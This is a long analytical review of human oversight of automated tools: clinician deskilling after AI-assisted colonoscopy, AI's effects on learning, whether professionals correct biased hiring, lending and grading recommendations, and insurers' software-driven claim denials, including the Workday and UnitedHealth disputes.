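The trial randomised examinations to AI or no AI, but it could not randomise whether they took place before or after AI was introduced. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists may therefore have seen different patients and been more rushed. The researchers could not check whether they were rushed because they had no data on withdrawal time, the time spent inspecting the bowel lining while withdrawing the scope. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomised to that group.

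Budzyń and colleagues answer that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the detection rate, and that the fall persisted after adjustment. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the rate, and adjustment only accounts for recorded differences. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The researchers also argue that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much for other reasons over so short a period. Their experience also makes it harder to believe that they lost a long-established skill within three months of using AI on some days.

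The examinations done with the software on give another reason to doubt that the endoscopists lost skill. They found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by a relative 20% or so. If it did so here, 25.3% with the software would correspond to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% they observed in examinations without it. A change that affected every examination, such as busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas, could therefore explain the whole fall without any loss of skill.

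Budzyń and colleagues interpret these figures differently. They suggest that endoscopists in the earlier trials may also have done worse without AI because they had become used to it, which would mean the trials exaggerated the software's benefit. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without knowing whether the endoscopists working without AI in each trial had used it before. The Polish numbers are too small to show which view is right.

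Even if the software did cause the fall, the endoscopists, who were switching between days with the software and days without it, may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while it was on. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different account, "skill reallocation", in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. In their account, doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is absent or wrong.

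In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted in Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, was less cautious and called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

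### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without the software, then with it, then again after the researchers had removed it altogether. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

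| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while the software was on. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual endoscopists, this group did about as well after the software was removed as before it was introduced (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34), so they had apparently neither learned from it nor lost skill by using it. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. Neither odds ratio accounts for differences between patients.

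Both results could be correct. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the software is gone. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so ordinary gains in experience could have hidden a small loss. This is especially true of the inexperienced endoscopists, whose last phase came on average 17 months after their first. Some of them also did very few examinations in that phase, one only 14.

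*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at one Japanese centre where half of the endoscopy rooms had detection software. The researchers used propensity-score matching to match each patient examined with the software to one examined without it who, judging by their recorded characteristics, had been equally likely to get it. This left 2,356 patients in each group. They then tracked the endoscopists' results with a cumulative sum, a running tally that shows whether performance is drifting up or down. In the rooms without software, endoscopists who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations improved, and those with lower rates stayed about the same.

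Three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and the study didn't include novices. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* points to a less reassuring result in the same data. Endoscopists found more large adenomas in the rooms without the software, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. However, the patients were not randomised, and invasive cancers are generally harder to overlook than small polyps, so the difference may also reflect which patients each room received, despite the matching.

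*Augmentation or erosion?* rates the Polish finding as a "signal", its term for a result that rests on a single study or on a design open to confounding. This cautious rating seems right, especially since the review did not weigh the Norwegian and Japanese results against the finding. Detection without AI fell at the Polish centres, but there is no good evidence that AI permanently damaged experienced endoscopists' skill.

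### Failing to acquire a skill

The Polish endoscopists had all learned their job before the software arrived, but their successors may learn it with the software already in use. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" only for the loss of an ability someone already has, and "never-skilling" for the failure to develop one because AI does the work that would have built it. Studies of experts can't show whether never-skilling happens, and studies of trainees often don't. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, for example, pooled randomised trials in which trainees found more adenomas with the software on, but none of the trials tested them afterwards with it off.

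In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower (d = 0.738, or about three quarters of a standard deviation) and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own.

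Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, stresses that the way people used the assistant mattered. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been people who would have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone would have learned over months in a job.

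Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three larger experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants solved problems with or without an AI assistant for most of a session of about 15 minutes. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve or skip.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without having had AI | Effect size (d) | Skipped (AI / no AI) |
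|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the effect, because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. The second experiment used a pretest without AI instead, and the effect shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that AI reduces persistence is weaker than the evidence that it reduces performance. In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Liu and colleagues tested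 people immediately and note that they don't know how long the effect lasts.

Other experiments found that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI during a study session learned about a quarter more, as measured by a later test without AI. A smaller gain remained a week later. Fan's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that the effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and tend to vary with how much of the thinking people do themselves.

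Most of the evidence for that explanation comes from comparing people who chose to use AI in different ways. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), for example, people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. A school trial that Fan describes is more informative because the researchers varied the kind of help. About a thousand students practised mathematics with GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. The hint version raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam.

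### Why a better tool can leave staff less prepared

An employer could respond by paying for practice, but may have little incentive to. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. Staff skill fades over time, and the organisation can pay for practice and training to rebuild it.

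The model measures the ability to tell faulty work from sound work with an index called d′ ("d-prime"). It converts the share of errors detected and the share of false alarms into positions on a normal curve, and takes the difference between them. A d′ of zero means that people are guessing. The sources of evidence add up as squares:

d′² = baseline + staff skill + checker

The baseline, 0.25, represents what people could detect without special training. Suppose that staff skill adds 2.46 to this, the checker adds 6.25, and staff raise false alarms on 5% of sound work. Then d′² is 8.96, d′ is 2.99, and the organisation detects 91.1% of errors. If the checker fails, d′² drops to 2.71 and the organisation detects 50.0% of errors.

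Staff with a good checker detect nearly everything, so extra skill helps the organisation little while the checker works. In the model, an organisation with a better checker therefore spends less on skill. Gan and Gan calculated what three organisations would do after a long period without interruptions.

| Checker's contribution | Routine work kept for practice | Staff skill | Errors detected with checker | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
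|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured. None of the three organisations is careless, since each foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from its errors. The one with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest, but it does very badly when it has to rely on people. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, its staff would detect 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%.

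Gan and Gan consider a minimum standard under which staff must always be able to detect at least half of the errors without the checker. This adds no cost with the two weaker checkers and raises total costs by about 15% with the best one. Promising to retrain people after a failure is no substitute. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to work, staff need 37% more skill at the outset than the standard requires. A cheaper option during an interruption is to tolerate more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors that the least practised staff detect from 21.5% to 50.6%.

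The model's main weakness as a guide to human oversight is that it assumes staff combine the checker's evidence with their own without deferring to it. The mammography readers in Nottingham did not do this. They overlooked more cancers when the software had failed to mark them. The model also calculates the reserve only for failures that somebody has noticed. If a checker starts missing errors and nobody notices, staff don't know that they need to rely on themselves.

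### Practice, testing and training

The most direct way to maintain a skill is to schedule work without the tool. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for endoscopists, either in routine work or on a simulator, but their letter does not test it. Other industries already require regular practice. According to Gan and Gan, US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days. In one study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. This supports regular practice but does not show how much a doctor or a loan officer would need.

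The main drawback of switching the software off for some colonoscopies would be that endoscopists miss more adenomas. The pooled trials suggest that, without the software, they would find an adenoma in about 8 fewer patients per 100. If a clinic switched it off for one examination in ten, the average reduction would be slightly under one patient per 100 examined. Endoscopists like the experienced Norwegians, who did no better with the software, might not miss any more adenomas without it.

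Testing people without the tool shows whether practice is working. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately. This is easy where both kinds of work already take place, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, a centre would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before adopting AI and 800 after. That is far too many for judging one doctor. Gan and Gan propose test sets with known errors planted among sound cases. Even 100 flawed and 100 sound cases would reveal only large differences in skill, and someone has to prepare new cases for every test. Unaided tests also need supervision. In the first two pilot studies for the programming experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that between a quarter and a third of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

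*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting beginners' access to AI until they reach basic competence. A qualifying test taken without AI could serve the same purpose. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that those who showed signs of using AI while practising tended to improve more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of elite contests that prohibit AI. The study is observational, but one possible explanation is that such contests select people who use AI to learn rather than to avoid learning.

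Beginners often benefit most from the tool, so delaying their access has a drawback. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the software and 31.9% without it, so withholding it would have left some patients worse off. Changing the kind of help the tool gives may avoid this trade-off, and the randomised school trial provides some support for that approach. For instance, a hospital could have trainees search recorded examinations before seeing the software's boxes, while leaving the software on when they examine patients.

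## Whether professionals correct unfair AI recommendations in hiring, lending and grading

In hiring, lending and grading, organisations expect human reviewers to catch an AI tool's errors and also to stop it from treating people unfairly, for instance by scoring women below equally able men. The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight partly to prevent such unfairness. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, sums up the usual reassurance as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". Researchers have tested whether personnel staff, bankers, teachers and recruiters do correct unfair recommendations.

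### Choosing applicants with a fair or a discriminatory tool

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment they ran for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, tripled it, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. HR staff earned more if the person they hired was good at sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower paid back more.

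About a third of the professionals chose without AI help. The others also saw a grade for each applicant from one of two tools, with plus and minus signs showing how each characteristic affected the grade. The "generic" tool used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" tool ignored both, which lowered accuracy from about 92% to 84.5%. The researchers told participants which tool they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

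Participants followed the two tools equally often, and neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the tools still changed whom participants chose. Participants without a tool favoured women, those with the fair tool favoured neither gender, and those with the generic tool favoured men. The generic tool also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair tool did not reduce nationality bias.

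The professionals rejected many recommendations, but their rejections did not cancel out the tool's bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, about equally with the fair tool, the generic tool and no tool. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The fair tool did not remove this personal bias, but it also did not give participants a more precise way to act on it, as the researchers had worried it might.

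Like many employees, most participants in the experiment had a reason to go along with their tool. They would have earned more by always following it, even if it was the discriminatory one, so overruling it could cost them money. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They could overrule the tool and knew what was wrong with it, so of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, they seem mainly to have lacked fitting intentions. A real recruiter would have more at stake than the few euros offered in the experiment, and would usually meet the applicant.

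### Following advice that confirms a stereotype

Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice mainly when it matches a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc proposed the idea in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Selective adherence differs from automation bias, in which people accept the machine's output regardless of whom it concerns. A loan officer with automation bias signs every refusal, while one who adheres selectively signs refusals for immigrants but reviews the file when the software refuses someone from a group he trusts.

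A loan officer's overall correction rate can hide the fact that he corrects errors more often for one group than another. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and the officer corrects 40 of these errors in one group and 10 in the other. His overall rate is 25%, the same as that of a colleague who corrects 25 in each. The colleague may just need more time per file. Extra time may not help the first officer, because he already looks closely when he wants to. A bank can distinguish between the two officers only by recording overrides separately for each group.

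The evidence for selective adherence among officials is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in one Dutch experiment that people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find this among civil servants, whom they tested shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to investigate childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the generic tool more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But these participants would have chosen many of the same applicants anyway, so the result does not by itself show that the tool influenced them more.

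### Teachers and harsh marks

A grading experiment tested whether reviewers treat an error differently when they think an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist told them which of the pupil's five answers were right. In the harsh version, four were right and the pupil deserved 8, while in the lenient version, one was right and the pupil deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, then asked them all to give their own mark.

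| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up further from the fair mark, by 0.20 points (14%) before adjustment. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% difference (0.30 points, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference.

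The table also shows that teachers left larger errors in the pupil's favour than against, whether the suggested mark was labelled as the AI's or a colleague's. They corrected the AI's harsh marks less fully than a colleague's harsh marks, but more fully than the AI's lenient ones. Because every teacher saw a suggested mark, the experiment can't show how much better they would have done without one. The checklist made the right mark easy to work out, so a lack of information probably didn't cause the remaining errors.

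The AI label had the largest effect on teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology. The effect was close to zero among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that staff who are comfortable with AI will check it more critically. Years of teaching experience made no clear difference.

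Goulas and colleagues think that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and ratings of its responsibility for about 47% (the two overlap). This explanation is shaky because the teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying a decision already made. They also rated the AI below a human colleague on ability even when it was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they deferred to it because it seemed more able. Megalokonomou herself calls the gap between what teachers said about AI and what they did the most surprising result (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

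### Danish recruiters who could search for themselves

Evidence from everyday work is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an algorithm recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could review or skip these recommendations, then search the database themselves. The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

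Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means parity and lower numbers mean women are underrepresented.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the recommendations | 0.79 |
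| – found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the recommendations produced the most balanced lists, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone. But recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy was to fill. The algorithm's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them, which implies about 0.68 for the rest. That 0.03 gap existed before any recruiter acted, and it makes up most of the 0.04 gap between the two groups of recruiters. Much of the apparent benefit of combining people and AI may therefore come from differences between the vacancies.

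A more reliable comparison uses the same vacancies throughout. For vacancies where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio was 0.71 among the algorithm's top picks and 0.79 among the people recruiters chose from its list, so human selection did make the list more balanced. Balance also improved as recruiters paid closer attention, from 0.73 among the candidates they saw to 0.78 among those they clicked on and 0.85 among those they contacted. The ratio can't show whether recruiters chose the best-qualified people, because it compares women and men across the whole database. However, candidates contacted for vacancies with more balanced lists were no less likely to respond positively.

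### Rejections that nobody reads

Unlike the Danish recruiters, a recruiter who receives only a shortlist cannot find people whom the algorithm left out, so in effect the software rejects them. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, half of them aged 40 or over. A careful reader would find 60 applicants worth interviewing, 30 in each age group. The software shortlists 50.

| | 40 or over | Under 40 | Total |
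|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Shortlisted | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Suitable but rejected | 18 | 6 | 24 |

The software has made 38 errors, shortlisting 14 unsuitable people and rejecting 24 suitable ones. A recruiter who judged every shortlisted candidate correctly would remove the 14 but reinstate none of the 24. Her final list would have twice as many younger candidates as older ones, even though none of her own decisions was biased.

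The employer can detect the imbalance by comparing selection rates, without reading any applications. The software shortlisted 6.4% of older applicants and 13.6% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.47. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, also cited by Kaya and Bogers, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But selection rates alone don't show whether the rejected applicants were suitable, so someone has to read some of the 450 rejected files to find out.

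In a random sample of 100 rejected files, a careful reader would find about five suitable people on average, four of them 40 or over. The chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. If the sample contained five, the employer could estimate that the software had rejected between 10 and 50 suitable applicants. But finding four older people and one younger one would not be enough to prove discrimination. An employer could instead sample ten rejected files from each of 100 similar vacancies. If the software behaved the same way each time, the reader would find about 40 suitable older applicants and 13 younger ones, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance.

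The cost depends on how long a file takes to read. At three minutes each, it would be:

| Files read for one vacancy | Time | Suitable applicants found |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist only | 2.5 hours | 36 |
| Shortlist and 10 rejected files | 3 hours | 36 or 37 |
| Shortlist and 100 rejected files | 7.5 hours | about 41 |
| All 500 files | 25 hours | 60 |

The readers should not know which files the software rejected, so it would make sense to mix in some shortlisted ones. Their own preferences can also distort the audit, and having two people read each file would help reveal this. The employer needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 to prevent bias, and Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names for many candidates.

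### Mobley v. Workday

A US court is now considering who rejects an applicant when an employer uses AI screening tools. The defendant, Workday, sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023, and other applicants later joined him. They argue that the tools disadvantage protected groups, which they can try to prove without showing intent.

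Workday replies that people make the decisions. In *'The claims in the suit are false'*, a spokesperson told ITPro that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools have "human oversight at their core". The company also says its technology considers only job qualifications. Software that leaves out protected traits can still produce unfair results, because other information can stand in for those traits. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out for reasons such as gaps in employment, which can result from illness or disability.

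Lin had already allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group. In her order for the Northern District of California (2025), she found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score and sort applicants. More than 15,000 people have since joined the group. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to let the race, sex, age and disability claims proceed as class actions.

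*The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, describes the plaintiffs' evidence. Their experts calculated that the rejection rate for Black applicants was more than 18 standard deviations from the rate expected without a disparity. This makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how large the disparity is. With half a million applicants in each of two groups and a rejection rate of around 90%, a difference of about one percentage point would be enough to produce that result. The plaintiffs also point to rejections that arrived at night or at weekends as a sign that no person was involved, though an employer could schedule emails about decisions a person had already made.

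On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the class actions and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the 15,000. Workday adds that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. That weakens any argument based on individual experiences of rejection, but it doesn't show that the features had no effect, since most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

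Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. If the case goes further, Workday's argument about human control will be more convincing where an employer's recruiters opened the low-ranked applications than where they opened only those at the top of the list.

### Aids to independent judgment

One way to protect a reviewer's judgment is to have her record it before she sees the tool's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them ask for it. In an experiment with 199 online participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced this reliance, so an employer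 should expect some resistance.

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation decide more independently, but not necessarily more fairly, since the professionals in the Commission's experiment were also biased when they worked alone. Reviewers must also then combine their own judgment with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A recruiter who reads the same CV as the software and agrees with it could similarly take the agreement as stronger confirmation than it is. On average, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but information about the patient's circumstances did. In hiring, a short call to the applicant might provide similar information.

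If the recruiter already reads every file on the shortlist, writing down a verdict first might add a minute per file, or 50 minutes in the example above. Judging all 500 applicants first would take the full 25 hours and remove most of the reason for using the software. Judging first also doesn't help applicants the software rejects unless the recruiter sees some of their files.

Requiring reasons can make people more careful. In a flight-simulation experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But if employees must give reasons only for overrides, agreeing with the tool becomes the easier option. An employer could instead ask for a sentence explaining every decision, or explaining all overrides and a random sample of agreements. The recorded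 reasons would also help the employer notice if staff keep making exceptions for the same kind of person.

Explanations look less promising. Everyone who used a tool in the Commission's experiment could see how gender and nationality affected the grade, yet participants followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one. The experiment had no group that saw grades without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations helped a little. But the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from them either. The participants whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for guidance on when to override the tool and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

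Training might provide some of this, but general familiarity with AI is a poor substitute, judging by the technologically confident teachers. Job experience may not be enough either. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Megalokonomou and her colleagues are developing a course that shows teachers when their judgment is likely to be wrong. Monash Business School gives no results for it yet, so it is unclear how much the course will help or how many hours it will take.

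In the Commission's experiment, correcting the tool had a clearer effect than anything the reviewers did. Replacing the generic tool with the fair one removed the bias against women, though the fair tool was about seven percentage points less accurate. Bias over nationality persisted, which showed that the improvement still depended on the people using the tool. Kaya and Bogers describe a similar result from an earlier experiment. Researchers gave people gender-balanced lists of candidates, which reduced gender bias in some occupations but not in those where the people choosing had strong preferences of their own.

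## Doctors who sign insurance denials prepared by software

When an American health insurer refuses coverage on medical grounds, laws, Medicare rules or the insurer's own policies usually require a clinician to make the decision, whereas hiring software can reject applicants whose files nobody reads. The clinician has the authority, and usually the expertise, to disagree with the software. Whether the clinician exercises any judgment before signing depends on the time available for each file, the targets staff have to meet and how the company earns its money.

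### Cigna's PxDx

The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check bills after treatment. The system checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the procedure billed. If it is, the system approves payment automatically. If not, the claim joins a batch that goes to one of Cigna's doctors, who can sign refusals for the whole batch without opening a patient's file. The news organisation ProPublica described the process in March 2023, drawing on internal documents and former employees. It reported that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

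At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one doctor.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool without AI, that it covers common, low-cost procedures, and that it speeds up payment to doctors. The company also said that nobody goes without care because of it, since the check happens after treatment. This matters, but a refusal can still leave the patient with the bill. Cigna's reply also didn't explain what the doctor's signature is for. The signature adds nothing if matching codes requires no medical judgment, and if it does, a doctor who has about a second and no file doesn't know enough about the case to oversee the decision effectively.

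The speed isn't a measure of how many refusals were wrong, and the courts haven't yet decided whether the practice was lawful. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* notes that the patients suing Cigna also put the pace at about one claim a second. On 30 October 2026 they asked a federal court in California to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

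### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute at UnitedHealth is about software that may influence a case before any doctor sees it. The company is a large provider of Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after they leave hospital. Many go to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation, and the plan pays for as long as they meet Medicare's criteria.

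The tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient with about six million others in a database. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists its outputs, including the expected length of stay, the likely improvement in the patient's abilities, the risk of returning to hospital and the support the patient will need afterwards.

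The forecast goes to a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, who stays in contact with the facility and the family. The coordinator uses it to help choose a date for reviewing the case. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators cannot refuse care. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

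UnitedHealth Group says that only medical directors refuse coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that their pay does not depend on how many requests they approve. Even if this is true, nH Predict's forecast can still affect the outcome. It influences when someone first asks whether coverage should end, and it may influence whether the coordinator approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who sees only referred cases.

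Targets for coordinators could therefore matter as much as the physicians' pay. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average. If a coordinator has 50 patients with an average forecast of 20 days, or 1,000 days in total, the target allows a deviation of 10 days. One patient who needed two weeks more than forecast would push the total past that limit, unless others left early.

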